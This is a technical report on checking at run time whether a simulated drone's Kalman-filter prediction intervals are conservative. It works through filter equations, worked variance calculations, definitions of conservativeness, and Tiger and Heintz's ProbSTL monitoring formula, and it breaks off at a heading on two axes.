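# Checking at run time whether a robot's predicted position intervals are wide enough

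## How a robot predicts where it will be

State estimation is the branch of robotics concerned with working out where a robot is and how fast it is moving, using sensor readings that are incomplete and slightly wrong. A state estimator is a program that does this by combining the readings with a model of how the robot moves. Planning and control software depends on the resulting estimate because a robot cannot read its own state directly, as Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues (2026) point out in *Principles of Robot Autonomy*.

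The same program can also use the robot's current position and velocity to predict its position one or two seconds ahead, with a range around it that should contain the real position with a stated probability, commonly 95%. Safety rules use these ranges. For example, a drone that must stay inside a permitted area can turn back in time if its software compares the predicted range, not just the current position, with the boundary. But if the range is too narrow, the software will allow flights that it should stop.

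The predicted ranges can be checked during operation by comparing each prediction with where the robot turned out to be. Tiger and Heintz (2020), in *Incremental reasoning in probabilistic Signal Temporal Logic*, wrote such a check as a logical formula and tried it on a simulated drone. Understanding their work requires some knowledge of the estimator they used, the Kalman filter.

### The Kalman filter

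Rudolf Kálmán published the Kalman filter in 1960, and it is still widely used. It stores a state, x, and a covariance matrix, P. For a robot on a straight track, x holds estimates of the robot's position and velocity, and P describes the expected errors in those estimates. P contains the variance of the position error (the expected squared error, whose square root is the standard deviation), the variance of the velocity error, and the covariance, which measures how much the two errors vary together.

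The simplest useful model of motion assumes constant velocity. After Δ seconds the robot has moved by its velocity times Δ, and the velocity has not changed. In the predict step the filter applies this rule to the state and enlarges the expected errors:

x⁻ = F x

P⁻ = F P Fᵀ + Q

The matrix F encodes the constant-velocity rule, and the raised minus sign marks values from before the next reading arrives. Q is the process noise, the variance that the filter adds at each step for motion its model does not describe. For position alone, the second line works out as follows:

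predicted position variance = position variance + 2Δ × covariance + Δ² × velocity variance + position term of Q

The third term makes long predictions much less certain than short ones, because a small error in velocity becomes a position error that grows for as long as the prediction runs.

When a sensor reading z arrives, the update step corrects the prediction:

K = P⁻Hᵀ (H P⁻Hᵀ + R)⁻¹

x = x⁻ + K (z − H x⁻)

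P = (I − K H) P⁻

H picks out the part of the state that the sensor measures, and I is the identity matrix. R is the measurement noise, the variance the filter assumes for its sensor readings. The innovation, z − H x⁻, is the difference between the actual reading and the expected one. The gain, K, sets how much of the innovation goes into the correction. For a sensor that measures position on one axis, the position gain is the predicted variance divided by the sum of that variance and R. It is close to 1 when the sensor is much more precise than the prediction and close to 0 when the sensor is much less precise.

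*A simple derivation of the Kalman filter* (Chiani, Petris and Win, 2026) gives an example in which a robot starts at 0 m with an estimated speed of 4 m/s, each with a variance of 1, and a sensor measures its position every half second. The predict step puts the robot at 2 m with a position variance of 1.26, but the sensor reads 1.8 m. With R at 0.04, the position gain is 1.26/1.30, or 0.969, so the estimate moves nearly all the way to the reading, to 1.806 m, and the position variance drops to 0.039. The velocity estimate also drops, from 4 to 3.92 m/s, although no sensor measures velocity. A robot that fell short of its predicted position was probably moving more slowly than estimated, and the filter uses the covariance between position and velocity to calculate the correction. Half a second later, the filter predicts 3.77 m but the sensor reads 4.3 m, so the velocity estimate rises to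 4.65 m/s.

An engineer has to supply Q and R. Q stands for effects such as unmodelled accelerations and disturbances from the environment, according to Gammelli and colleagues. *Weak in the NEES?* (Chen, Heckman and colleagues, 2018) states that if the model and both noise levels are exactly right, the equations guarantee that the filter's stated errors match its real ones. They rarely are, so engineers tune them, and Q often ends up as a "fudge factor" for everything that the model gets wrong. Chiani and colleagues warn that too small a Q can make the estimate converge slowly or drift away from the truth. Too large a Q makes the estimate jumpy.

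The readings z appear in the equation for x but not in the equations for P. With fixed settings, the filter's stated uncertainty therefore depends on F, H, Q, R and the timing of the readings, but not on how accurate its predictions have been, so P would stay the same even if the real errors tripled.

### From a variance to a 95% interval

If the errors follow a Gaussian distribution, the familiar bell curve, then 95% of them lie within 1.96 standard deviations of the mean. So the 95% prediction interval on one axis is

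predicted position ± 1.96 × √(predicted position variance)

In the second step of the example above, the predicted position is 3.77 m and its variance is 0.269. The standard deviation is therefore 0.52 m. Multiplying it by 1.96 gives a half-width of 1.02 m, so the interval runs from about 2.75 to 4.78 m. Tiger and Heintz use the same factor in an altitude experiment, where a standard deviation of 0.4 m gives a safety margin of 0.784 m.

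Chiani and colleagues show that the Kalman filter is the best linear unbiased estimator for zero-mean noise of any distribution, provided that the variances are right. But using 1.96 standard deviations on either side of the prediction as a 95% interval assumes a Gaussian distribution (a bell curve). Noise with occasional large jumps can have the same variance as Gaussian noise but put a different share of outcomes outside that interval.

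### The simulated drone

Tiger and Heintz, of Linköping University in Sweden, flew a simulated DJI M100 (Matrice 100), a quadcopter that *Enhancing Lattice-based Motion Planning with Introspective Learning and Reasoning* (2020) describes as a commonly used research platform. The simulator reproduces the drone's non-linear dynamics in three dimensions, but the planned paths all lie at one height, so only the two horizontal coordinates matter. A model predictive controller steers the drone by repeatedly solving for the sequence of control signals that gives the best path over the near future, within set limits. Control and sampling both run at 50 Hz, giving one new position every 0.02 s.

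The estimator is far cruder than the simulator. Tiger and Heintz call it "simple and very approximate". It is a constant-velocity Kalman filter and, unlike many textbook versions, has no term for the controller's commands. When the controller brakes, the filter still predicts that the drone will continue at its old velocity, and Q has to account for the difference, even though another program on board planned the braking.

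Both terms of Q grow with the length of the step. The table gives them along one horizontal axis, both for the step between two readings and for a prediction with a one-second horizon (how far ahead the prediction reaches).

| Term of Q | Formula | Δ = 0.02 s | Δ = 1 s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position | 1.5² Δ²/2 | 0.00045 m² | 1.125 m² |
| Velocity | 1.5² Δ | 0.045 (m/s)² | 2.25 (m/s)² |

R is 0.0001² m², which corresponds to a standard deviation of 0.1 mm. A simulator can provide positions that accurate. For outdoor flight with GPS, DJI's *Support for Matrice 100* lists a horizontal hovering accuracy of 2.5 m. That figure includes both control and sensor error, so it can't directly replace R, but it shows how favourable the simulated conditions are. Because R is so small, the filter's position estimate almost matches each reading, and nearly all the uncertainty in a prediction comes from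 the velocity estimate and Q.

Tiger and Heintz draw their intervals as ellipses without stating a width, so the widths below, for one second ahead, are this report's own calculations from their settings.

It starts with the velocity variance, V. After many readings V settles at a value that one full cycle of predicting and updating leaves unchanged. Since the readings are nearly exact, the position variance and the covariance are close to zero after each update. The next predict step of 0.02 s then gives

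- position variance: 0.0004V + 0.00045
- covariance: 0.02V
- velocity variance: V + 0.045

The update reduces the velocity variance by the square of the covariance divided by the position variance. (Strictly, R belongs in that divisor too, but it is some 55,000 times smaller than the position variance.) Setting the result equal to V gives

V = V + 0.045 − 0.0004V² / (0.0004V + 0.00045)

which rearranges to V² − 0.045V − 0.050625 = 0. The positive solution is V = 0.2486 (m/s)², a standard deviation of about half a metre per second.

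For the prediction itself Δ is 1 s, so the velocity variance carries over into position in full, and the position term of Q comes on top:

0.2486 + 1.125 = 1.374 m²

The square root of the variance is 1.172 m, and the half-width of the 95% interval is 1.96 times that, or 2.30 m. If the filter predicts that the drone will be at 10 m on some axis, the interval runs from 7.70 to 12.30 m. For the next reading, 0.02 s ahead, the half-width is under 5 cm.

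The calculation uses the paper's prediction formula, which covers the whole second in a single step. Running the predict step fifty times at 0.02 s each would give a narrower interval. The noise would then add only 0.750 m² to the position variance instead of 1.125 m², for a total of 0.999 m² and a half-width of 1.96 m (1.96 times a standard deviation of almost exactly 1 m). The results differ because the position term of Q grows with the square of the step length, so fifty short steps add less noise than one long step. Anyone who reproduces the check has to know which method produced the predictions, since the choice changes the width by about 15% even with the same settings.

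### Runtime monitors and the modelled specification

A runtime monitor is a separate program that checks a stated property while the robot operates, without steering it. At every sample, the monitor evaluates a condition on the sensor values and estimates, and reports when the condition fails. Tiger and Heintz see monitoring as a complement to formal verification, which is mathematical proof before deployment that a system meets its specification. They argue that for a robot among people, wind and other vehicles, such a proof tends to need unrealistic assumptions about the surroundings. Gammelli and colleagues similarly argue that nobody can list in advance all the situations autonomous robots will meet.

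Tiger and Heintz prove that a monitor of directly measured signals reliably detects only violations that last at least as long as the longest gap between samples. The alarm can come as late as one such gap after the violation starts, plus computing time. At 50 Hz the gap is only 0.02 s, but even a prompt alarm is of little use once the drone has crossed the boundary. One of their rules therefore requires a probability above 0.95 that the drone will be inside its permitted rectangle one second from now, which leaves some time to act. That probability comes from the same mean and variance as the 2.30 m interval, so they add another formula to monitor the predictions themselves.

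No estimator gives good intervals under all conditions. Its designers assume certain speeds, accelerations, noise levels and surroundings, which make up its modelled specification. Tiger and Heintz describe a robot operating "outside of assumed specifications", for example in a new situation. Parts of such a specification may be written down. For the real M100, DJI gives a maximum tilt of 35° and a maximum climb of 5 m/s, and Dronedesk's *DJI Matrice 100*, a third-party data sheet, adds a top speed of 17 m/s in GPS mode and a wind limit of 10 m/s. These are limits of the aircraft, however, and the estimator's own limits may be recorded only in the values of Q and R.

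Tiger and Heintz tuned the process noise of the drone's filter for "lower velocities", but that choice appears in the program only as the number 1.5 in Q. A drone that accelerates steadily at a m/s² for one second ends up a/2 metres from where a constant-velocity prediction puts it. Even with a perfect velocity estimate at the start, a steady 4.6 m/s² therefore carries it to the edge of the 2.30 m interval. A quadcopter that holds its height at a tilt of 35° accelerates sideways at about 6.9 m/s², ignoring air resistance. The written limit for the real aircraft therefore permits manoeuvres that these filter settings do not cover, and someone who read only one of the two documents would not notice the mismatch.

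R can depend on unstated assumptions about the surroundings in the same way. DJI tells owners that an M100 may drift two to three metres up and down while hovering because of errors in the barometer that measures its height. It lists heavy wind and air flow between buildings among the possible causes. An engineer who sets R for that barometer on a calm day over an open field gets a value that is too small in a windy street.

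## What makes a prediction interval conservative

Engineers call a prediction conservative if it does not understate how wrong it may be. Tiger and Heintz's safety rules depend on conservative predictions, since a rule that requires a probability above 0.95 is only as reliable as the probability the filter supplies. But the exact definition differs between robotics, statistics and satellite navigation, and a prediction can meet one definition and fail another.

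### The altitude experiment

Tiger and Heintz compared four safety rules on a simulated drone that moves up and down near a minimum altitude of 3 m. The experiment lasted 300 seconds, with ten altitude readings a second. The standard deviation of the reading error rose and fell between 1 cm and 40 cm in a three-second cycle, and the Kalman filter received the correct standard deviation at every step.

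| The rule reports "safe" if | Violations caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| the raw reading is above 3 m | 68.3% | 7.4% |
| the filter's estimate is above 3 m | 86.7% | 6.5% |
| the filter's estimate is above 3.784 m | 100% | 65.6% |
| Pr(altitude above 3 m) is above 0.95 | 99.85% | 18.7% |

The middle column gives the share of samples in violation at which the rule raised an alarm, and the last column gives the share of safe samples at which it did the same. The fixed margin of 0.784 m is wide enough for the worst readings, so it is far too wide for the good ones. The probability rule has a margin too, but it shrinks and grows with the filter's uncertainty. For a Gaussian distribution, the estimate must lie 1.645 standard deviations above the limit, which is 16 cm when the standard deviation is 10 cm. (The comparison is slightly unfair to the fixed margin. Its factor of 1.96 leaves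 only 2.5% of the distribution below the limit, whereas the probability rule permits 5%. A margin of 0.658 m would have matched it.)

The paper labels these rates inconsistently. In its results table, a "true positive" is a safe sample that the rule correctly reported as safe, but a "false positive" is a false alarm. An earlier example uses "false positives" for missed violations. Quoting the results as caught violations and false alarms is clearer.

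The published rates are consistent with 675 violations among 3,000 samples, which means the probability rule missed only one violation. However, the table reports that the drone satisfied the 3.784 m rule in a third of its safe samples. This is very unlikely if the drone followed the printed altitude formula, which never exceeds 3.7 m, so either the formula or the table must contain an error. The ranking of the rules is plausible, but the exact percentages are less reliable.

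The probability rule works well only if the filter's standard deviation is accurate. If the filter reports 0.2 m when the true value is 0.4 m, the rule accepts an estimate 0.33 m above the limit. The drone would then be too low in about 21% of such borderline cases, instead of 5%. Tiger and Heintz guarded against this by deliberately overestimating the uncertainty to compensate for their crude motion model.

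### Coverage

The simplest definition of conservative uses coverage, the share of outcomes that fall inside their predicted intervals. *Recipes for Calibration Checks in Safety-Critical Applications* (Valentin, 2026) defines a predictor as calibrated if its coverage matches every stated level, so that 50% intervals contain 50% of outcomes and 95% intervals contain 95%. A conservative predictor's coverage may be higher than the stated level, but not lower.

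If a robot's prediction errors follow a Gaussian distribution with a standard deviation of 1 m, a filter that reports a standard deviation of 1 m is calibrated. A filter that reports 2 m is conservative, and its 95% intervals contain more than 99.9% of outcomes. One that reports 0.5 m is overconfident, and its 95% intervals contain only 67% of outcomes. The predictions are equally accurate in all three cases, because accuracy depends only on how close the predicted positions are to the outcomes. A filter with errors of 1 cm is very accurate, but it is overconfident if it reports 1 mm.

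"Consistent" is a less reliable term. *On the Equivalence of the General Covariance Union and Minimum Enclosing Ellipsoid* (Bochardt and Uhlmann, 2010) uses it as a synonym for conservative. Engineers who tune Kalman filters often use it to mean that a filter's stated errors match its actual errors, so they would call a filter that greatly overstates its errors inconsistent.

### Covariance

Work on combining estimates usually defines conservative in terms of the covariance matrix. Trumpf, Zamani and Manzie (2025), in *Conservative fusion of unbiased partial state estimates*, give the standard condition

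P̂ ⪰ P

where P̂ is the stated error covariance and P the true one. The symbol ⪰ means that P̂ − P has no negative eigenvalues. In practical terms, the stated variance must be at least as large as the true variance in every direction.

*Formal Definitions of Conservative PDFs* (Lubold and Taylor, 2019) gives an example that shows why the stated variance must be large enough in every direction. The true variances along two axes are 4 and 1. Stated variances of 4 and 2.25 satisfy the condition. Stated variances of 2.25 and 9 do not, because 2.25 is less than 4, even though they describe an ellipse with more than twice the true area. Some definitions based on entropy, a measure of overall spread, would accept them. A robot facing a wall along the first axis would then have too narrow an interval in the direction of the wall.

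Bochardt and Uhlmann compare the stated covariance with the expected squared error, which includes systematic error as well as scatter. If the drone from the flight experiment braked and ended up about 2 m short of every one-second prediction, with a scatter of 0.5 m, the expected squared error would be 2² + 0.5² = 4.25 m², about three times the filter's stated variance of 1.374 m². The predictions would not be conservative, even though the scatter alone would be well within the stated variance.

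For zero-mean Gaussian errors on one axis, the covariance and coverage definitions agree. For other errors, a predictor can meet either definition and fail the other. Meeting the covariance definition guarantees only that an interval of ±1.96 standard deviations contains at least 74% of outcomes, by Chebyshev's inequality, which holds for any distribution. A predictor that is exactly right 96% of the time and 10 m off otherwise meets the coverage definition with a 95% interval of ±2.30 m. It fails the covariance definition because its expected squared error is 4 m², while that interval corresponds to a variance of only 1.38 m².

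Conservative inputs do not guarantee a conservative result either. If two position estimates each have a variance of 1 m² and share the same error, the Kalman equations for independent estimates give a combined variance of 0.5 m², while the true variance is still 1 m². This matters in practice because temperature and vibration cause errors that persist from one reading to the next in almost any sensor, as Bochardt and Uhlmann point out. Trumpf and colleagues therefore also define when a combining rule preserves conservativeness: conservative inputs must always produce a conservative output, whatever the unknown correlation between their errors. They prove that covariance intersection gives the smallest covariance of any unbiased linear rule with this property. In the example, it gives the true variance of 1 m².

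### Whole distributions

A covariance matrix gives little information about the shape of a non-Gaussian distribution, so Lubold and Taylor compare whole distributions. For each probability α, they find the smallest region that has that probability under the stated distribution and the smallest that has it under the true one. The stated distribution is strictly conservative if its region encloses the true region at every α.

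For Gaussian distributions with the same mean, this is equivalent to the covariance condition. But as α approaches zero, each region shrinks to the peak of its distribution, so the two peaks must coincide. The braking drone's predictions peak in the wrong place, so they cannot meet the definition however wide the intervals are. The definition also cannot be used for combining estimates, because a program that does not know what information two estimates share cannot work out where the true peak is.

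Lubold and Taylor therefore add a weakly conservative definition. The stated distribution must allow every outcome that can really occur. Two more conditions must hold for all α above some threshold α′, which can be any number below 1:

- The stated distribution gives the true distribution's smallest regions no more probability than they really have.
- The stated distribution's own smallest regions contain at least the stated share of outcomes.

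The second condition applies the coverage definition only at high levels α. In one of the paper's examples, the true distribution has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, while the stated one has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1.5. The stated 95% interval contains 97% of outcomes, but the stated 50% interval contains only 48%. The condition holds when α is about 0.67 or higher.

Lubold and Taylor prove that several common ways of combining estimates produce weakly conservative results, under some assumptions about the inputs. But the definition allows any choice of α′, which is a serious weakness for a safety check. In the same example, a stated distribution with a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of 1.1 is weakly conservative, because any Gaussian with a larger variance than the true one is. Its 95% interval runs from 0.84 to 5.16 and contains only 20% of outcomes. Weak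 conservativeness is therefore useful for 95% intervals only if α′ is known to be 0.95 or less.

### Overbounding in satellite navigation

Satellite navigation for aircraft uses a stricter idea called overbounding. A receiver calculates its position from its distances to several satellites, and each distance has an error. An overbound is a simple distribution that is at least as pessimistic as the real errors. Li, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Cauchy-Gaussian Overbound for Heavy-Tailed GNSS Measurement Errors*, give the original version, which DeCleene published in 2000. With F(x) as the probability that the error is at most x, it requires

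F_bound(x) ≥ F_real(x) wherever F_real(x) ≤ ½

F_bound(x) ≤ F_real(x) wherever F_real(x) > ½

For any distance from zero, the bound must therefore assign at least as much probability to errors beyond that distance as they actually have, on the positive and negative sides separately. Every interval centred on zero then has at least its stated coverage.

The bound must also hold when errors are added, because the position error is a weighted sum of the distance errors. DeCleene proved that it does if the errors and the bounds are all symmetric around zero with a single peak. Real errors often have a bias or a lopsided shape. A later version handles these with two Gaussians, one shifted left and one shifted right, whose cumulative curves enclose that of the real error. The error in a Kalman prediction of position is also a sum of several parts, so bounds on the parts must hold for the total.

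An overbound can be wider than necessary. Large satellite errors are more common than a Gaussian distribution would predict, so a Gaussian bound needs a large standard deviation to cover them, which makes it much too wide for ordinary errors. Li and colleagues use a Cauchy distribution for the small errors and keep the Gaussian for the large ones. This reduced the average vertical protection level (the limit on height error that a receiver calculates for a permitted risk) by 15% for simulated symmetric errors. For real, asymmetric errors, the reduction was 47% compared with a common Gaussian method. Both methods are conservative, but the tighter one lets aircraft use the system more of the time.

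### The probability of one event

Tiger and Heintz formally define a predicted distribution as conservative with respect to an event, such as "the altitude is above 3 m", if it does not overstate the probability of that event. They also require that the filter never underestimate the probability of a violation. The two conditions are equivalent because the probabilities of the event and its violation add up to 1.

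This definition requires less than the others, because the distribution may have any shape as long as one number is right. It also fits the purpose, since the safety rule uses that number. But it does not support everything that Tiger and Heintz derive from it. They use it to prove that a rule with a probability threshold will not miss a violation between two samples, but the definition only limits how often violations are missed. For example, a stated probability of 0.96 passes a threshold of 0.95, and if it is exactly right, the drone is still too low in 4% of such cases.

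In their drone experiment, Tiger and Heintz use "conservative" in the coverage sense. They call the predictions for fast flight not conservative because the later positions lie far outside the 95% ellipses. In the rest of the paper, they do not separate the two meanings. The distinction matters little for a minimum altitude but a great deal for small obstacles.

### Intervals in two dimensions

If each horizontal axis has a 95% interval and the errors on the two axes are independent, both coordinates fall inside their intervals in 0.95 × 0.95 = 90.25% of cases. Measured against a 95% target for both coordinates together, a perfectly calibrated filter would appear to miss about twice as often as it should.

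Valentin recommends an ellipse for Gaussian predictions in several dimensions. In two dimensions, an ellipse that reaches k standard deviations contains the outcome with probability 1 − exp(−k²/2), so 95% coverage requires k = 2.45. An ellipse drawn at 1.96 standard deviations, the one-dimensional value for 95%, would contain only 85% of outcomes.

The drone's filter has the same standard deviation on both axes, 1.172 m for a one-second prediction, so its ellipse is a circle. The options are as follows:

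| Region | Reach from the predicted position | Joint coverage if calibrated |
|---|---|---|
| Square from per-axis 95% intervals | 2.30 m on each axis | 90.25% |
| Square widened to 95% overall | 2.62 m on each axis | 95% |
| 95% circle | 2.87 m in every direction | 95% |

Whether an outcome counts as inside the predicted region can depend on the region's shape. An outcome 2.2 m off on both axes is inside the 2.30 m square but outside the circle, because it is 3.1 m from the prediction. The reverse happens when an outcome is 2.5 m off on one axis and exact on the other. Tiger and Heintz's formula uses the per-axis intervals and multiplies the two probabilities, so the ellipses in their figures don't show exactly what the monitor checks.

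### Averages over slow and fast flight

Coverage is an average, and an average can hide a dangerous group of cases. Consider a filter whose 95% intervals have a coverage of 99% in slow flight and 60% in fast flight. If the drone flies fast a tenth of the time, the overall coverage is

0.9 × 0.99 + 0.1 × 0.60 = 0.951

The filter meets the coverage definition, although four in ten of its intervals miss the drone's actual position during fast flight, when the drone has the least time to react. If the share of fast flight rises to 30%, overall coverage drops to 87%, even if the filter doesn't change. A coverage figure is therefore hard to interpret without a description of the flights used to measure it.

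Statisticians distinguish marginal coverage, which is the overall average, from conditional coverage, which is the coverage under particular circumstances. Valentin considers the worst failure for safety to be a predictor that is overconfident exactly when it reports low uncertainty. The suggested remedy is to divide the predictions into three to ten groups by stated uncertainty and check each group's coverage separately.

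That remedy would not work for the simulated drone, because once its filter settles, it gives the same uncertainty for every one-second prediction, and all the predictions would fall into one group. An engineer would have to sort them by speed or acceleration instead. No finite amount of data can establish correct coverage in every possible circumstance, so someone has to decide which circumstances matter.

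### When a wider distribution lowers the stated risk

Widening a prediction is the safe choice in some cases but not all. Valentin recommends larger variances for an overconfident predictor and calls this "always directionally correct", since it makes planning software more cautious. This holds for the altitude rule as long as the estimate is above 3 m, because a wider distribution puts more probability below the limit. It also holds for a drone that must stay inside a permitted area and is predicted to be there.

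When an obstacle is small, overstating the uncertainty in a predicted position can lower the calculated collision probability, so it is not always conservative. Balch, Martin and Ferson (2017) studied this problem for satellites in *Satellite Conjunction Analysis and the False Confidence Theorem*. Satellite operators estimate how far apart two objects will be at their closest approach, and the collision probability is the part of the estimated distribution that lies within the objects' combined radius. If the best estimate is a near miss, this probability is tiny when the uncertainty is small. It rises with the uncertainty as the distribution spreads into the collision zone, then falls once the distribution is so wide that hardly any of it lies in that zone. This fall is known as probability dilution.

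Worse tracking data can make a collision look less likely. When the uncertainty is ten times the satellites' combined radius, the calculated probability of safety is always at least 99.5%, even if the two are about to collide head-on. Balch and colleagues report that ratios of uncertainty to combined radius above ten are normal. Even a very low alarm threshold misses more collisions as this ratio grows. With a collision probability threshold of 0.00044, which one NASA group used for high-risk cases, operators would detect 91% of impending head-on collisions at a ratio of 10, 65% at a ratio of 20, and none above a ratio of about 34.

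The same can happen to a drone heading straight for the centre of an obstacle. Suppose a collision occurs if the drone comes within 1 m of that centre. If the errors on both axes have the same standard deviation S, in metres, the calculated collision probability is 1 − exp(−1/(2S²)). This is 86% for S = 0.5 m and 31% for S = 1.172 m, the value from the drone's filter. Once S exceeds about 3.1 m, the probability falls below 5%, so a rule that permits a collision risk of up to 5% would let the drone continue. The wider distribution has ample coverage and a larger covariance, and may even be strictly conservative, but it overstates the probability that the drone will avoid the obstacle. It therefore fails Tiger and Heintz's definition for that event.

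Researchers disagree about what dilution means. Balch and colleagues attribute it to assigning probabilities to facts that are fixed but unknown. They prove that any smooth distribution over such a fact will give high confidence to some false statements. Their proof uses a zone around the true value so small that it receives almost no probability, so the false claim that the value lies outside the zone looks nearly certain. Elkantassi and Davison (2021), in *Space Oddity?*, see no paradox. They reason that the objects will either collide or not, so the true probability is 1 or 0, and the calculated figure is an estimate that changes with the quality of the data. They find that this estimate tends to be too low, since random errors usually make the objects appear further apart than they are. They recommend estimating the distance at closest approach instead, with a confidence interval.

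Both sides agree that a low collision probability calculated from poor data is weak evidence of safety. *Statistical Inference on the Miss Distance Compared to Collision Probability* (Elkantassi, Chavez-Demoulin and colleagues, 2025) reports that some operators therefore use the highest collision probability that any plausible level of uncertainty would give. Balch and colleagues recommend moving a satellite whenever the uncertainty regions of the two objects overlap. Similarly, a drone could turn back whenever the 95% region around its predicted position touches an obstacle. Under such a rule, widening the region can add alarms but cannot remove any.

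## Checking each prediction against the later position estimate

A robot in flight rarely has access to ground truth, so it cannot measure its coverage directly. It can, however, compare the position it predicted a second ago with the position it estimates now. Tiger and Heintz built their check on this comparison. At every sample, the filter and the monitor go through the following steps:

1. The filter takes in the new reading and produces the current estimate, which has a mean and a standard deviation on each axis.
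2. The monitor retrieves the prediction about the present moment that the filter made one second ago.
3. It calculates the 95% interval of that prediction on each axis.
4. It calculates how much of the current estimate's probability lies inside the interval on each axis, and multiplies the two results.
5. If the product is at least 0.95, the prediction passes. If not, the monitor reports a violation.

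Suppose the filter predicted that the drone would be at 10 m on one axis, with an interval from 7.70 to 12.30 m. If the estimate a second later is 11.5 m, with a standard deviation of 0.1 mm, practically all of its probability lies inside the interval, and the prediction passes on that axis. If the estimate is instead 12.6 m, practically all of its probability lies outside the interval, and the prediction fails.

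The check uses 95% to set both the width of the stored interval and how much of the current estimate must lie inside it. The two values could differ, and Tiger and Heintz present the check as one possible constraint of its kind.

At 50 Hz, the monitor has to keep the filter's last 50 states. It can calculate the old prediction when needed, as long as it starts from the old state and leaves out all readings that have arrived since.

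### Reading the formula

Signal Temporal Logic (STL), which Oded Maler and Dejan Ničković introduced in 2004, is a language for stating conditions on quantities that change over time. Its simplest statements are comparisons such as "altitude > 3". Operators such as "always" and "eventually within 4 seconds" turn these into statements about a whole flight. STL treats each quantity as a plain number with no uncertainty.

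Tiger and Heintz's extension, Probabilistic Signal Temporal Logic (ProbSTL), adds estimates and predictions in the form of probability distributions. The expression Pr(…) gives the probability of an event, which a formula can then compare with a threshold. The formula as a whole is still either true or false. In this language the check is

Pr(insidePI(Position 0|0, Position 0|-1, 0.95)) ≥ 0.95

The number before each vertical bar is the time the estimate is for, and the number after it is the time of the last reading used, both in seconds relative to now. Position 0|0 is the current estimate, and Position 0|-1 is the prediction of the current position made one second ago. The event insidePI(x, y, 0.95) occurs when x lies inside the 95% probability interval of y.

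The safety rule that looks one second ahead uses Position 1|0. One second later, that prediction becomes Position 0|-1, so the check examines the same predictions that the safety rule used.

If samples arrive irregularly, there may be no stored state from exactly one second ago. The monitor then uses the nearest one, which is off by at most half the longest gap between samples. This changes the horizon slightly, but the prediction is still for the present moment. When two stored states are equally near, the paper's definition selects the later one, while its worked example uses the earlier one.

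At the first sample, the same rule picks the current state as the nearest stored one, so the formula compares the estimate with itself. Each axis then gives exactly 0.95, the product is 0.9025, and the monitor reports a violation before the drone has moved. An implementation should therefore start the check only once it has a full second of stored states.

### Progression, cost and delay

The original STL monitoring algorithm works backwards from the end of a recorded signal, so it cannot raise an alarm during a flight. Tiger and Heintz instead use progression, which evaluates a formula one sample at a time. At each sample, the monitor evaluates the parts of the formula it can and rewrites the rest as a condition on later samples.

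For example, suppose a drone below 10 m must climb above 10 m within five seconds. When a sample puts the drone at 9 m, the monitor starts tracking the condition "above 10 m within five seconds". If the drone is still too low two seconds later, the condition becomes "above 10 m within three seconds". The condition is met as soon as the drone climbs above 10 m, and it fails if the time runs out first.

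The formula for the prediction check does not grow with each rewriting, although some formulas do, exponentially in the worst case. With "always" in front of the check, each sample that passes leaves the same formula for the next one. The first failure makes the "always" formula permanently false, so a monitor that should also report later violations has to restart that formula or evaluate the check without "always" at every sample.

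Tiger and Heintz prove that one step of progression visits each part of the formula once, so the total computation time is proportional to the formula's length multiplied by the time needed to calculate the probabilities. For Gaussian estimates in two dimensions, calculating each probability takes four values of the cumulative distribution and one multiplication.

More demanding monitors already run in real time. *SENTIL* (Quansah and Bonnah, 2026) describes a tool for PrSTL, a different logic with a similar name. The tool draws random samples around each sensor reading and evaluates the formula on every sample. In a driving simulation with data at 500 Hz, it took a median of 0.64 ms per frame. On a Raspberry Pi 4, a small, cheap computer, it monitored 60 specifications at 85 Hz during a two-hour drive in a physical vehicle without missing a deadline. The prediction check is much simpler,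 so computing time should not prevent it from running at 50 Hz.

The monitor is guaranteed to detect a violation within little more than 0.02 s of the formula becoming false, but a bad prediction cannot make the formula false until its outcome is known. If the drone starts to brake at 6.9 m/s², it departs from its earlier predictions by half the deceleration times the square of the elapsed time. The monitor raises an alarm only when this difference reaches 2.30 m, after 0.82 s. By then the safety rule has used 50 newer predictions that the monitor could not yet check.

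With a shorter horizon, the monitor could check each prediction sooner, but it would miss more hard braking. With the drone's settings, the interval's width is proportional to the horizon, while the error from steady braking is proportional to the square of the horizon. Halving the horizon to half a second therefore doubles the deceleration needed to reach the edge of the interval, from 4.6 to 9.2 m/s².

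### How far off a prediction may be on one axis

Let S be the standard deviation of the stored prediction, s that of the current estimate, and d the distance between their means. The interval reaches 1.96 S to either side of the predicted mean. The share of the current estimate inside it is

p = Φ((1.96 S − d)/s) − Φ((−1.96 S − d)/s)

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard Gaussian distribution that lies below z. (The paper describes its function for the half-width as if it were one-sided, but the printed expression is two-sided and gives the factor of 1.96 that an interval needs.)

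When the means coincide, d is zero and p is at least 0.95 as long as s is no larger than S. When s is well below S, only the nearer end of the interval matters. A Gaussian distribution has 95% of its probability below the point 1.645 standard deviations above its mean, so the condition p ≥ 0.95 becomes

d ≤ 1.96 S − 1.645 s

This is almost exact until s reaches about three quarters of S. For the simulated drone, S is 1.172 m and s is 0.0001 m, so the first term is 2.30 m and the second is less than 0.2 mm. On one axis, the formula therefore amounts to checking whether the current estimate is within 2.30 m of the predicted position.

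With less precise sensors, the second term matters. The table shows the largest deviation that passes when S is 1.172 m, on one axis and in two dimensions with equal deviations on both axes. The last column gives the share of one-axis comparisons that would pass if the filter's settings were exactly right.

| s as a share of S | Largest d, one axis | Largest d on each of two axes | Passes if calibrated, one axis |
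|---|---|---|---|
| nearly 0 | 2.30 m | 2.30 m | 95% |
| 0.25 | 1.82 m | 1.72 m | 89% |
| 0.50 | 1.33 m | 1.15 m | 81% |
| 0.75 | 0.85 m | 0.57 m | 73% |
| 0.90 | 0.52 m | none passes | 69% |

The last column follows from how variances add in a correctly tuned filter. A prediction's error has variance S². Later readings have corrected part of that error, and the part that remains has variance s². The distance between the two means reflects only the corrected part, so its variance is S² − s². As the current estimate becomes less precise, this distance shrinks, but the permitted distance shrinks faster, so the check rejects more predictions whose intervals are exactly right.

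At a horizon of one second, the effect is small for a reasonably accurate sensor. If the drone's position sensor had noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 m, and R matched it, the filter would settle at s = 0.18 m and S = 1.44 m. The check would allow a deviation of 2.53 m, and a calibrated filter would pass 92% of the time. But for predictions 0.1 s ahead, S would be only 0.27 m and the pass rate would drop to 75%. Anyone who uses this check with a short horizon or a noisy sensor should work out the pass rate first, or the monitor will report violations when nothing is wrong.

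### Two axes

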